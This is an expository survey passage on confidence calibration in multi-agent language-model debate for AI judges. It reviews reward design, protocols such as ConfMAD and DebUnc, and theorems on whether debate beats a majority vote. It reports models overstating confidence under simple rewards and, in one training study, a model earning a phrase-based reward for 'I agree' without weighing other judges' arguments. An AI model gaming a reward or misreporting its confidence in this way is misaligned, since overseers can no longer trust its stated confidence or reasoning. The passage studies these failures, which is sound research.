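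Some simple rewards encourage a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose a model that states confidence $w$ gains $w$ points for a right answer and loses $w$ for a wrong one. If its probability of being right is $p$, its expected score is $(2p-1)w$, so a model that is right 60% of the time does best by always stating 100%.

The penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence would be infinite, so the researchers convert the 0-to-10 confidence scale into numbers strictly between 0 and 1. On ordinary questions, the model was usually right and stated maximum confidence, so most attempts earned the same reward and gave it little to learn from. Training worked better on about 10,000 harder questions.

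After this training, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama and from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen. Calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama and from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen. Accuracy rose by only about one point for each model, so nearly all of the improvement was in the confidence scores. Repeated sampling still ranked answers better, but a trained model needs only one call.

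### What debate does to confidence

Measuring confidence on single answers doesn't show how well it works in a debate. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied token probabilities in debates about how to score student essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, the Constructor, argued for a score, and another, the Auditor, criticized that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated each argument on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay, and flagged severe failures such as invented evidence.

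Higher token probabilities correlated with better-rated reasoning, more strongly for the Constructor (average correlation 0.34) than for the Auditor (0.18). They also separated arguments with severe failures from the rest better for the Constructor (AUROC 0.80) than for the Auditor (0.63).

These correlations are probably too high, because each is the strongest that Keramati and colleagues found after trying many ways of summarizing the probabilities. They also measure agreement with another AI judge, and the paper reports no link to whether the final essay score was right. The difference between the two roles still matters for a panel, because a judge can only correct the others by criticizing their reasons, and the token probabilities were least informative for the critic in this experiment.

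Stated confidence tends to rise whatever happens in the debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 two-sided policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, both models privately estimated their chance of winning. Since one side wins each debate, accurate estimates would average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end.

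When models debated copies of themselves, their estimated chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimate still rose from there to 57.1%. Prompting them to consider how the opponent could win reduced the rise to about three points. Judges in a panel might behave differently, because they are free to switch sides, while these models had to defend an assigned side and were estimating their chance of winning an argument.

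Confidence still rises in debates where models are free to change their answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran 7,300 tasks with groups of open models that read one another's answers, reasons and confidence scores. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 5.5 points, to 93.1 out of 100, in groups that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points, to 89.3, in groups that ended with a wrong one.

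Subtracting the gains from the final figures shows that groups that ended with the right answer began about nine points more confident than those that ended wrong, but finished less than four points ahead. A ceiling effect may explain part of this narrowing, because a group that starts at 88 has little room to rise. Whatever the cause, anyone who uses the final numbers as weights has lost most of the difference that could have identified the wrong groups. Models also became more confident after changing their answers, including when the group ended up wrong.

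In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten copies of a small model for three rounds on hard math and science questions. In one condition, the copies read one another's answers, reasons and confidence. There were two controls. In the first, each copy revised its answer alone, and in the second, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems.

All three conditions (debate, solitary revision and reading unrelated reasoning) ended with extreme overconfidence. After debate, copies of Ministral-3-8B stated an average confidence of 98.9% on the science questions but were right 59.0% of the time. The copies that were right were only half a percentage point more confident than those that were wrong. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, this gap was smaller after debate than after solitary revision. It was also smaller after reading unrelated reasoning,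 so peer pressure can't be the whole explanation. Adding other text to the prompt seems to make the confidence scores more alike, even without debate.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports the test closest to an AI judge's work, in which copies of one model checked whether source texts supported a set of claims. The AUROC of confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, so in this test debate slightly improved how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, but the separation stayed weak. A copy's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence and at only 0.10 with being right. Verdicts with 60 to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, so a panel that trusted the most confident copy would have done worse than one that trusted a moderately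 confident copy.

*Refine and Align* (2025) found that calibration also got worse with more rounds when models answered questions about images. The calibration error rose from 0.146 to 0.188, and the researchers settled on a single round.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable if the judges had independent evidence, but they mostly share it. The increase is also as large for wrong groups as for right ones, so it can't come from learning the truth. It looks more like the double counting that the corrected Bayesian rule prevents, combined with models' general tendency to become surer as the conversation gets longer.

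A correction fitted before a debate may not hold in later rounds. Lin and Hooi fitted their Platt curves on round-0 answers and applied them in every round. On the arithmetic benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, this lowered the calibration error of stated confidence in the final answers only from 0.37 to 0.23, although the same method had reduced the error on the fitting data to 0.04 or less. Fitting a separate curve for each round would correct the average confidence, but it couldn't restore a difference in confidence between right and wrong verdicts that the debate had removed. A protocol could preserve that difference by continuing to show each judge's round-0 confidence, though that number would no longer apply once the judge switched its verdict.

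### Protocols that pass confidence along

Protocols differ in what they pass between models and in whether the models or a program do the weighting. In *ReConcile*, the 2023 protocol by Chen and colleagues, the models see one another's stated confidence, with no fixed rule for how much weight to give it. A program weights the answers by confidence only in the final vote, where the weighting made little difference. The program corrects the stated confidence with a fixed function, which Lin and Hooi criticize for ignoring differences in reliability between models.

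In *DebUnc*, by Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), a program calculates each copy's uncertainty from its token probabilities, so no copy has to state a number. In one version, the program writes the resulting confidence into the next prompt. In another, it changes the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one, so that words from a more confident copy have more influence on the copy reading them.

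Changing the attention worked better than writing the score into the prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with commercial models available only through an interface. The gains also depended on the quality of the uncertainty measure. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes the improvements from both *DebUnc* and Lin and Hooi's protocol as limited.

That protocol, ConfMAD, is the most thoroughly tested of those that need no special access or training. It pairs GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 and works as follows.

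1. Each model answers alone, giving reasons, an answer and a confidence score. A program corrects the score, usually with Platt scaling.
2. In each of two further rounds, GPT-4o-mini speaks first and its partner second. Each reads the whole history, including the corrected scores. The prompt tells it to pay special attention to the scores and to look more closely at answers with low ones.
3. If the two still disagree at the end, the program takes the answer with the higher confidence.

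The headline comparison overstates what passing confidence adds to the debate itself. In the version without confidence, a coin flip settled any final disagreement, so some of the gain came from breaking ties better. Each model's accuracy in the last round is a cleaner measure. Passing Platt-scaled token probabilities raised this accuracy in all 16 combinations of model, partner and benchmark, by 0.8 to 7.8 points and by 3.2 on average. Platt-scaled stated confidence did about equally well.

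Some of these gains mostly recovered accuracy that debate without confidence had lost. On MMLU, Llama got 82.0% alone, 76.7% after a debate without confidence and 83.4% after one with it. On the arithmetic benchmark, Phi-4 got 76.0% alone, 69.0% after a debate without confidence and 75.5% after one with it. In both cases, a strong model had too often adopted a weaker partner's answer, and the confidence scores mostly prevented that. On competition math, by contrast, debate helped even without confidence, and adding confidence scores raised accuracy by another one to five points.

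Passing the scores also made the pairs agree more, by around 11% for GPT-4o-mini and Llama on MMLU, and in most settings more pairs agreed on the right answer. Accuracy rose less with all three models in one debate. Lin and Hooi also had the models write in parallel instead of taking turns, as in the reference protocol, and accuracy stayed about the same.

It is hard to tell how the models use the scores. In one published example, models debated which crops people grew at prehistoric Yang-shao sites in China. GPT-4o-mini first chose an option that included maize, with 71% confidence. Llama chose another, with 85%, and pointed out that maize came from the Americas. GPT-4o-mini then switched. Llama had both the higher score and the decisive argument, so either could have caused the change. In its last message, GPT-4o-mini cited Llama's "high confidence score of 92", although the transcript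 shows only scores of 85 and 84.

*CortexDebate* (2025) tries to keep overconfident models from dominating by controlling which messages each model receives. A program estimates how much each model would benefit from each of the others' messages, using a trust formula that combines credibility, reliability, intimacy and self-orientation. It passes on only the messages that seem useful, so a low-scoring model has no influence, however confident its wording. Leaving out messages also shortens the prompts, which can help by itself, so a gain over full debate doesn't show how much the trust scores contributed.

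### Training models to use one another's confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trains models in three stages to state their own confidence scores and to use the scores they read. The researchers ran the debates with Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in groups of five copies over five rounds.

1. For 5,000 questions, the researchers sampled the model repeatedly and used the agreement among samples as a target confidence. A short round of ordinary training taught the model the output format and these targets.
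2. Reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward then improved the stated confidence.
3. In the last stage, the model received a question together with the group's previous answers, reasons and confidence scores, and wrote a revised answer. It earned a reward for being right as well as the logarithmic reward for its new confidence.

In the last stage, a correct answer counted for more than three times as much as accurate confidence. The researchers expected this weighting to teach the model when to trust another judge's score, because trusting the right judge leads to more correct answers. But at first the model stopped discussing the other answers and wrote only its final choice. The researchers then added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" or "skeptical". That reward checks only whether the words appear, so the model could earn it without considering the other judges' arguments.

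The paper's example of the trained behavior shows that a model can go entirely against the confidence scores. The question was which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two copies of the model answered waning crescent, with confidence 2 and 3 out of 10, two answered full moon, both with confidence 3, and one answered third quarter, with confidence 2. Full moon had the highest total confidence, but one of the copies that had chosen it switched to third quarter, the correct answer, because it found the reasoning for that answer stronger. It then stated a confidence of 8, although several of its reasons were wrong.

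#### Diverse first answers

Copies of one model often give the same answer, so the researchers also changed how a debate begins. They sampled ten answers and chose five that included as many different ones as possible. This raised the average number of different answers among the five from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama. The share of debates in which at least one copy began with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

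This selection favors rare answers, whether they are right or wrong. If nine of ten samples agree, the one that differs always gets a place among the five. The method therefore relies on the debate to recognize a rare answer that is right and reject one that is wrong. The selection would probably help less in a panel that chooses between two responses, because with only two possible verdicts it can at most guarantee a dissenter.

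#### Results against a majority vote

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The confidence method's training data included GSM8K but not GPQA.

| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.908 | 0.335 | 0.870 | 0.290 |
| Debate without confidence | 0.847 | 0.339 | 0.850 | 0.316 |
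| Debate with trained confidence | 0.910 | 0.350 | 0.882 | 0.352 |
| Debate from diverse first answers | 0.920 | 0.334 | 0.863 | 0.321 |
| Diverse first answers, Learn2Agg training | 0.893 | 0.353 | 0.891 | 0.350 |
| Diverse first answers, trained confidence | 0.932 | 0.361 | 0.890 | 0.352 |

With Qwen, the trained version scored 6.3 points higher on GSM8K and 1.1 points higher on GPQA than the same debate without confidence. It beat a majority vote by 0.2 and 1.5 points, which would be about three of 1,319 questions and seven of 448 on the full test sets. Across all eight tests in the paper, the trained debate beat the vote every time with Qwen and seven times with Llama, so the advantage is fairly consistent, though some margins are tiny.

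With diverse first answers, Qwen's accuracy reached 0.932 on GSM8K and 0.361 on GPQA. On GSM8K, half of the 2.4-point gain over the vote came from the diverse first answers alone, which need no training. On GPQA, diverse first answers without training did not improve Qwen's accuracy.

The researchers do not say whether the majority vote used answers from the trained model or the original one. If it used the original, the comparison mixes the effects of debate and training. The calibration stage alone raised accuracy on single answers by about one point on hard questions, similar to Qwen's gains over the vote. The last stage rewarded right answers directly and may have raised accuracy further.

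In one experiment, the trained Qwen model continued an ordinary debate from its first answers. It corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones than the untrained model did starting from the same answers, so better first answers can't explain the result. But training may have made the model better at solving the problems, which would produce the same result even if it ignored the confidence scores.

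The comparison with Learn2Agg better isolates what confidence adds. Learn2Agg trains the model to pick the best of the group's answers, without rewarding accurate confidence. When both methods started from diverse first answers, the version with confidence beat Learn2Agg in 15 of 16 tests, by an average of 1.6 points. So rewarding right answers during revision doesn't fully explain the results, at least in that setting. Learn2Agg on its own beat a majority vote in only half of the tests.

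That comparison also can't show what confidence adds to an ordinary debate, because the paper reports Learn2Agg only with diverse first answers. The version with confidence went through an extra stage of training, and no test separates the benefit of stating better confidence from the benefit of using other models' confidence. The largest gain over a majority vote on these two benchmarks, 6.2 points for Llama on GPQA, hardly depended on confidence. With the diverse start, Learn2Agg reached 0.350 there and the confidence method reached 0.352.

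Comparing the debate with a majority vote among the fully trained model's first answers would settle much of this. A second vote could use as many samples as the debate uses calls, which is 25 for five copies over five rounds, or 30 with the diverse start. For AI judges, the test would need verdicts on other models' answers, which none of these training experiments included.

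## What the theorems say about whether debate moves judges toward the truth

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners cannot knowingly disagree. He considered two people who start from the same prior probabilities, receive different private evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If both know the probability each now assigns to some claim, both know that the other knows this, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

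John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described a conversation that leads to this state in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Two people take turns announcing their probabilities, and each updates on what they learn from the other's announcement. If the evidence can take only finitely many forms, they reach the same probability after finitely many turns.

For example, suppose someone draws a whole number from 1 to 9 at random, and the question is whether it is either 3 or 4. Ann learns which of the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Ben learns which of the ranges 1–4 and 5–8 contains it, or that it is 9. The number is 1.

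1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3.
2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2.
3. Ann says 1/3 again.
4. Ben reasons that if Ann had been told 4–6, his answer of 1/2 would have shown her that the number was 4, and she would have said 100%. So she must have been told 1–3, and he now says 1/3 too.

Ann's second answer repeats her first, but Ben still learns from it because he can work out what she would have said if she had seen different evidence. The debate protocols don't ask language models to reason this way, and adopting another judge's number is much easier.

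Two people can also agree on a probability that differs from the one their combined evidence supports. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the bits match. Each says 50% whichever bit they hold, so they agree at once, even though they would know the answer if they showed each other their bits. Chu and Shen's example of the two connector types works the same way.

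Exchanging beliefs never makes ideal reasoners less accurate on average. Suppose a judge gives each of two verdicts a 50% chance, then hears from a colleague who has independent evidence and is right 70% of the time. The judge's belief in the right verdict becomes 70% if the colleague is right and 30% if wrong. On average it rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

### Counting colleagues' answers

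The judges in Choi and colleagues' model are simpler, because they only count answers. Each judge holds a positive number for every possible verdict and chooses each verdict with a probability equal to its number's share of the total. A judge with 3 for response 1 and 2 for response 2 chooses response 1 60% of the time. After each round, the judge reads everyone's last answer, including its own, and adds one to a verdict's number each time that verdict appears. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and adding the counts is the Bayesian update for it.

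Let $S$ be the total of a judge's numbers, $p$ the share on the right verdict, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If the colleagues have the same belief, each is right with probability $p$, so on average $np$ of the answers are right. The judge's expected belief after the round is

$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p$$

The belief in the right verdict is therefore a martingale. In a panel of seven, the judge with counts of 3 and 2 starts with a belief of 3/5 = 60%. That belief moves to 8/12 = 67% if five of the answers are right and to 6/12 = 50% if three are, but the average over all outcomes is still 60%. This process is called a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same color.

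The proof works only if each judge's belief equals the average belief of the judges it reads. This condition holds when identical judges all read one another, when each judge rereads only its own answers, and when identical judges debate in separate groups. It can fail when judges form a line or a ring and read only their neighbors. If the judges differ but all read one another, the panel's pooled belief is still a martingale as long as every judge's numbers have the same total.

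These judges gain nothing from seven colleagues, although an ideal reasoner gained 8 points from one. In this model, a colleague's answer is a random draw from a belief the judge already holds, so it contains no information about the truth. Someone who knew this would ignore the answer, but the counting judge adds it anyway, so its belief drifts at random with no tendency to move toward the truth.

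The model also leaves out the reasons, which are the main argument for holding a debate. The message "the code fails on an empty list" counts as one answer, like any other. Suppose that in one round a share $a$ of the wrong judges switch to the right verdict and a share $b$ of the right judges switch to the wrong one. Average accuracy then changes by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

If 60% of judges are right and 10% of them switch to the wrong answer, 15% of the wrong judges have to switch to the right answer to keep average accuracy the same. Debate raises accuracy if good reasons persuade more than 15% of the wrong judges to switch. The counting model assumes this can't happen, so the theorem can't show that it doesn't.

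Choi and colleagues therefore also measured the average accuracy of five judges over five rounds and called the results "essentially flat". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy did stay at about 46% when it chose the more helpful and less harmful of two texts, the task closest to an AI judge's work, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The researchers also reran single rounds of the logic debates five times each, and the average result was within 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy before the round. A drift of one or two points per round would be hard to see in that test but would add up over five rounds.

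### What unanimity costs

If the judges come to agree but their average accuracy doesn't change, the panel ends up less accurate than a majority vote on their first answers. With seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, that vote is right 71% of the time. Once all seven always give the same verdict, the panel is right exactly as often as its average member. If that average is still 60%, the panel is 11 points less accurate than the vote.

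If each judge in every round copies the last verdict of a randomly chosen panel member, the expected share of right verdicts never changes, and eventually all the judges agree. A panel that starts with four right judges out of seven agrees on the right verdict 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, although a majority vote at the start would have been correct.

Choi and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "majority vote does essentially all the work". But when debate makes judges converge without raising their average accuracy, it removes the gain from voting. Debate would have to raise the average judge's accuracy from 60% to 71% to match a vote taken without it.

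In the counting model, the judges never converge. In a panel of seven, each judge's total grows by seven per round, so later answers matter less and less. The chance that two judges disagree can fall by at most 22% of its initial value, however long the debate lasts. Hu and colleagues found that most real panels were all right or all wrong by round 2, so language models must give each other's latest answers much more weight than the counting model does.

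In the model, debate reduces the vote's advantage even if the judges don't converge. If each of seven judges starts with 3 for the right verdict and 2 for the wrong one, a vote is right 71% of the time before debate and 69% after one round. In that round every judge adds the same seven answers to its numbers, so the judges are more likely to be wrong together.

The accuracy lost through unanimity depends on how independent the judges were. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, a seven-judge vote is right only 60.4% of the time, so unanimity could lower accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The loss is therefore often small for copies of one model. It is largest for a panel of different models with different weaknesses, because voting would have improved their accuracy the most.

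The researchers' theorem about the vote is less useful at these panel sizes. It applies to $N$ independent judges who are each right with probability $p$ above one half, and guarantees that the majority is right with probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$$

For seven judges with 60% accuracy, the guarantee is 13%, far below the true figure of 71%. The guarantee reaches 71% only with 62 or more judges.

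The martingale proof implies that a better debate would need right answers to gain more influence than wrong ones. To test this, Choi and colleagues used the reference labels to freeze each judge as soon as it gave the right answer. After five rounds on formal logic, accuracy was 68% instead of 50%. Much of that gain may come from the freezing itself, though, because a judge that guessed at random among four options and stopped at the first right answer would be right 76% of the time after five tries.

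Two versions that don't need the labels use the panel's last majority answer as a stand-in for the truth. In one, a judge who agreed with the majority keeps its answer, and in the other, each judge adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both were more accurate on average than ordinary debate, probably because they preserved the vote's result, since the majority answer contains no information that a vote wouldn't already use.

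### Weighting answers by confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses the same counting model, except that each answer adds its stated confidence to the judge's totals instead of adding one. If right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones, the right verdict's share tends to grow, which makes the judge's belief in that verdict a submartingale.

Suppose 40% of the answers are right, and right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6. The right verdict's share of the total confidence is

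$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6} = 50\%$$

If the weights are the other way around, the share is 0.24/0.78, or 31%. The judge's belief moves only part of the way to this share, because its existing numbers still count:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,q, \qquad \lambda = \frac{S}{S+W}$$

Here $W$ is the total confidence of the answers that the judge reads, and $q$ is the share of that confidence on the right verdict. In a panel of seven with $S = 5$, a belief of 40% rises to about 45% after one round and about 55% after five. With the weights reversed, it falls to about 35% after one round and 27% after five.

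If the weights never changed, the verdict with the higher confidence would approach 100% of the vote, whatever the first vote was. The final accuracy would then depend on how often the right verdict had the higher confidence.

#### The condition on confidence

The informal version of the theorem requires that more confident answers are more likely to be right on average, but the proof requires a stronger condition. For every judge and every round, given the debate so far, the right verdict's expected share of the confidence must be at least as large as the judge's chance of being right. This must hold on the question being debated, and a good calibration score over a whole benchmark doesn't ensure that it does.

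In the paper's example about the phase of the Moon, 20% of the answers were right, but the right answer had only 2 of the 13 points of confidence, or 15%. A confidence-weighted update would have moved the panel away from it in that round.

The condition probably fails most often when copies of a model share a misconception, because they are then likely to be both wrong and confident. Even when the condition holds, the effect can be tiny. With the half-point gap in confidence that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured after debate, a 40% share would rise only to 40.1%.

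#### A gap in the proof

One step of the proof replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which generally differ, and the theorem is false as stated. Suppose two judges are each at 50%, for a total of $S = 1$, and each reads only the other's answer. Right answers have confidence 1.0 or 0.1, equally often, and wrong answers always have 0.5. Right answers then have higher confidence on average, at 0.55, so the condition holds.

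The judge's new belief is 75% after a right answer with confidence 1.0, 54.5% after a right answer with confidence 0.1, and 33.3% after a wrong answer. These cases occur 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, so the belief falls to 49.1% on average, although the theorem guarantees that the average won't fall.

The gap matters little in practice. It closes if, for every level of confidence, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed that level, which is a natural way to make the condition precise. In larger panels, a reversal can also happen only if the two average confidences are very close.

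#### Comparison with a vote

The researchers also conclude that confidence-weighted debate can do better than a majority vote in expectation. This doesn't follow from the upward drift, because the drift is in one judge's belief, while a vote combines many judges' answers. With weights of 0.9 and 0.6, one round raises the belief of judges who start at 60% to about 65%, which is below the 71% chance that a majority vote of seven such judges' first answers is right.

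The same confidence numbers could also improve a vote without debate. A vote among the seven judges with those weights is right whenever at least three of them are, which is 90% of the time. The example is artificial because in it confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. But a fair test of confidence-weighted debate has to compare it with a confidence-weighted vote.

The paper's other theoretical result is a proof that starting a debate with more varied answers helps if debates that begin with more distinct answers succeed more often. That condition assumes most of what needs proving. To illustrate the result, the researchers treat a debate as successful if at least one first answer is right. That would be true if judges always recognized the right answer, but in the counting model they don't.

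In that model, the share of first answers that are right is what matters. Choosing varied answers raises that share when right answers are rare and lowers it when they are common. Suppose eight of ten samples are right and the other two are different wrong answers. Choosing the five most varied keeps both wrong answers and three right ones, so the share falls from 80% to 60%. If instead one sample is right and the other nine share a mistake, the share rises from 10% to 20%.

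### The proof that debate beats a vote

Hu and colleagues have the most optimistic theorem. In their model, a judge first settles on an interpretation of the task, which they call a latent concept, and its verdict depends on that interpretation. In the earlier example about bombs, one interpretation might be that the better answer is the one that avoids safety issues, and another that it is the more informative one. After reading the others' responses, the judge updates its belief in each interpretation $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

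$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

where $x$ is the task and $z_j$ is the response of judge $j$. The product is the multiplication of likelihood ratios from the Bayesian rule, applied to interpretations instead of verdicts.

The model assumes that one true interpretation leads to the right verdict more often than any other, that the task is most probable under it, and that every interpretation starts with a nonzero probability. It also assumes that the responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. The researchers defend this last assumption by arguing that judges write in parallel. But from round 1 on, the judges have all read the same earlier responses, so multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence repeatedly.

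#### One supportive response

The first theorem compares two sets of responses. The first set contains at least one response that is more likely under the true interpretation than under any other, and the second contains none. According to the theorem, judges who read the first set will be more accurate in the next round.

The proof shows that a supportive response multiplies the odds of the true interpretation by more than one. It then concludes that the first set must give higher odds than the second, without comparing the other responses in the two sets. Suppose a judge starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the true interpretation. In one panel, a single response is twice as likely under the true interpretation, but the other six are each three times as likely under the wrong one. The odds become

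$$2 \times 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^6 = \frac{4}{729}$$

or a probability of about 0.5%. In another panel, all seven responses are equally likely under both interpretations. Nothing supports the true one, but the odds stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. The theorem ranks these panels the wrong way around.

The argument shows that adding a supportive response to an otherwise unchanged panel raises belief in the true interpretation. This is a reason to include a good argument in the debate, but it doesn't show that one is enough.

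#### From one round to the final verdict

The second theorem is that the debate's final verdict is right more often than a majority vote on the first answers. It adds the assumption that at least one first response supports the true interpretation, and its proof has three steps:

1. The vote's accuracy is at most the average judge's accuracy in round 0 plus an error term, $\varepsilon_0$.
2. The average judge's accuracy rises in every round.
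3. The final verdict's accuracy is at least the average judge's accuracy in the last round minus another error term, $\varepsilon_T$.

Together, these steps show that the debate's accuracy is greater than the vote's accuracy minus $(\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_T)$. Hu and colleagues then drop the error terms, calling them "negligible for large $n$ or well-calibrated agents".

For independent judges, $\varepsilon_0$ is the entire accuracy gain from voting. With seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, that gain is 11 points. If the debate ends in unanimity, $\varepsilon_T$ is zero, and the proof guarantees only that the debate is right more often than a single judge. A debate that raised accuracy from 60% to 65% would satisfy every step of the proof and still be six points less accurate than the vote.

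A larger panel makes the error term larger. With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the vote is right about 98% of the time, so the error term is about 38 points. The term is small only when the judges' errors are so correlated that voting hardly helps.

The second step has a separate problem because it relies on the first theorem, which compares two panels in the same round, not one panel's accuracy in successive rounds. The added assumption also guarantees a supportive response only in round 0. If the other six judges persuade the lone dissenter to change its position, round 1 has no supportive response.

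The researchers' results include exceptions to the theorem. When seven copies of Llama-3.1-8B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, debate was right 74.0% of the time and a majority vote was right 81.8% of the time. Debate beat the vote in most of their tests, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments, not the proof.

### How first opinions get amplified

In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to data, and it gives a different picture. They had language models play Fibonacci Nim against GPT-4o. In this game, players take turns removing stones from a pile, and each may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. Mathematicians know the best move in every position, so the researchers could tell whether a popular move was also a good one.

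The researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how likely a model was to choose each move, and compared these estimates with its choices after three rounds of debate. Whenever a model initially chose a move more than half the time, debate made it choose that move even more often, whether the move was good or bad.

Their formula describes two agents. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an agent chooses a move before the debate and $p_t$ the chance after $t$ rounds. If both agents propose the move, they keep it. If only one does, it wins with probability $p_0$, so an argument is as persuasive as its conclusion was popular at the start:

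$$p_{t+1} = p_t^2 + 2p_t(1-p_t)\,p_0$$

Subtracting $p_t$ from both sides gives the change per round:

$$p_{t+1}-p_t = p_t(1-p_t)(2p_0-1)$$

The change is positive when $p_0$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so a verdict that starts with a majority moves toward 100% support and one that starts with a minority moves toward zero. An even split stays where it is. The researchers conclude that a debate can't recover a right answer that starts below 50%.

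The table applies the formula to a choice between two verdicts and compares the result with a vote among seven independent samples of the same model.

| Chance that one judge is right at first | After three rounds of amplification | Majority vote of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 97% |
| 60% | 74% | 71% |
| 40% | 26% | 29% |
| 20% | 2% | 3% |

The results are nearly the same, and so is the number of model calls, since two agents debating for three rounds make eight calls, including their first answers. If debate works this way, it is roughly another way of taking a vote. Like a vote, it would improve accuracy on cases where the model is usually right and reduce it on cases where the model is usually wrong.

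On a single case, this contradicts the counting model, where the belief stays flat on average. But the benchmark averages that Choi and colleagues measured are consistent with both. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half the cases and a 20% chance on the other half. Amplification moves these to 98% and 2%, but the average stays at 50% because the changes cancel out.

Unanimity doesn't distinguish random copying from amplification either, because both lead to it. A direct test would be to measure how often the initial majority wins in panels that start with a four-to-three split. It should win 57% of the time if judges copy each other at random, and much more often under strong amplification.

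Oh and colleagues cite an average residual of −2.5% as evidence that the formula fits closely, but errors above and below the curve cancel in an average. With 20 samples, an estimate near 60% also has a standard error of about 11 points.

The formula is also inconsistent for more than two options. If three moves start at 40%, 35% and 25%, their probabilities after one round add up to only 79%. This is less of a concern for an AI judge choosing between two responses. But the data come from a game that these models play badly, and they may be worse at recognizing a good argument there than when checking a fact.

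If first opinions decide the outcome, the best time to intervene is before the debate. Oh and colleagues had models restate the game's rules and work out a general strategy before choosing a move. Without any debate, this raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of best moves from 40% to 57%, averaged over four games. Giving each agent a different prompt then led to more wins than giving both the same one. For AI judges, the equivalent would be improving the instructions for the first verdict before adding rounds of debate.

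*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes the same tendency by adapting spin models from physics, in which each particle takes one of a few states and tends to align with its neighbors. It uses them to explain how debating LLMs develop a collective bias. The tasks include investment recommendations and judging other models' answers.

Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu had already given a theoretical reason for such echo chambers in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), using the same latent concepts as Hu and colleagues' proof. As *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) restates their central lemma, a judge's next answer depends on a baseline and a skew. The baseline is what the judge would conclude from the task alone, and the skew is the product of the probabilities of the other judges' responses under each interpretation.

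Each added judge multiplies the skew, while the baseline stays the same. Suppose a judge's own reading of the case gives odds of 100 to 1 for the right interpretation, and seven other judges each write a response that is twice as likely under the wrong one. Multiplied together, the seven responses give odds of 2⁷, or 128 to 1, for the wrong interpretation, which is enough to overturn the judge's reading. If the seven found their evidence independently, the judge should change its mind. If they are copies repeating one misconception, their responses together are worth only 2 to 1, and the judge should still favor the right interpretation by 50 to 1.

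Estornell and Liu's remedy is to remove responses that repeat one another before the next round. Hu and colleagues tried a version of this with AI judges, passing on the five most varied of the seven responses after each round. With only two possible verdicts, this mostly protects dissenters, so a split of six to one becomes four to one. The method didn't reliably improve accuracy. On the sports questions, the four models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.5 points, less than the standard error. Hu and colleagues suggest that judging tasks may offer too few possible answers and lines of reasoning for the method to help.

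## Rules for deciding when to stop

After each round, the program running a debate must either stop or run another. Another round requires one model call per judge, and these calls are longer than those in the first round because each prompt also contains the other judges' evaluations. Stopping late can reduce accuracy as well as waste money, since judges sometimes change right verdicts to wrong ones. Most stopping rules check whether the judges have stopped changing their verdicts, which is much easier to measure than whether the verdicts are right.

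### A fixed number of rounds

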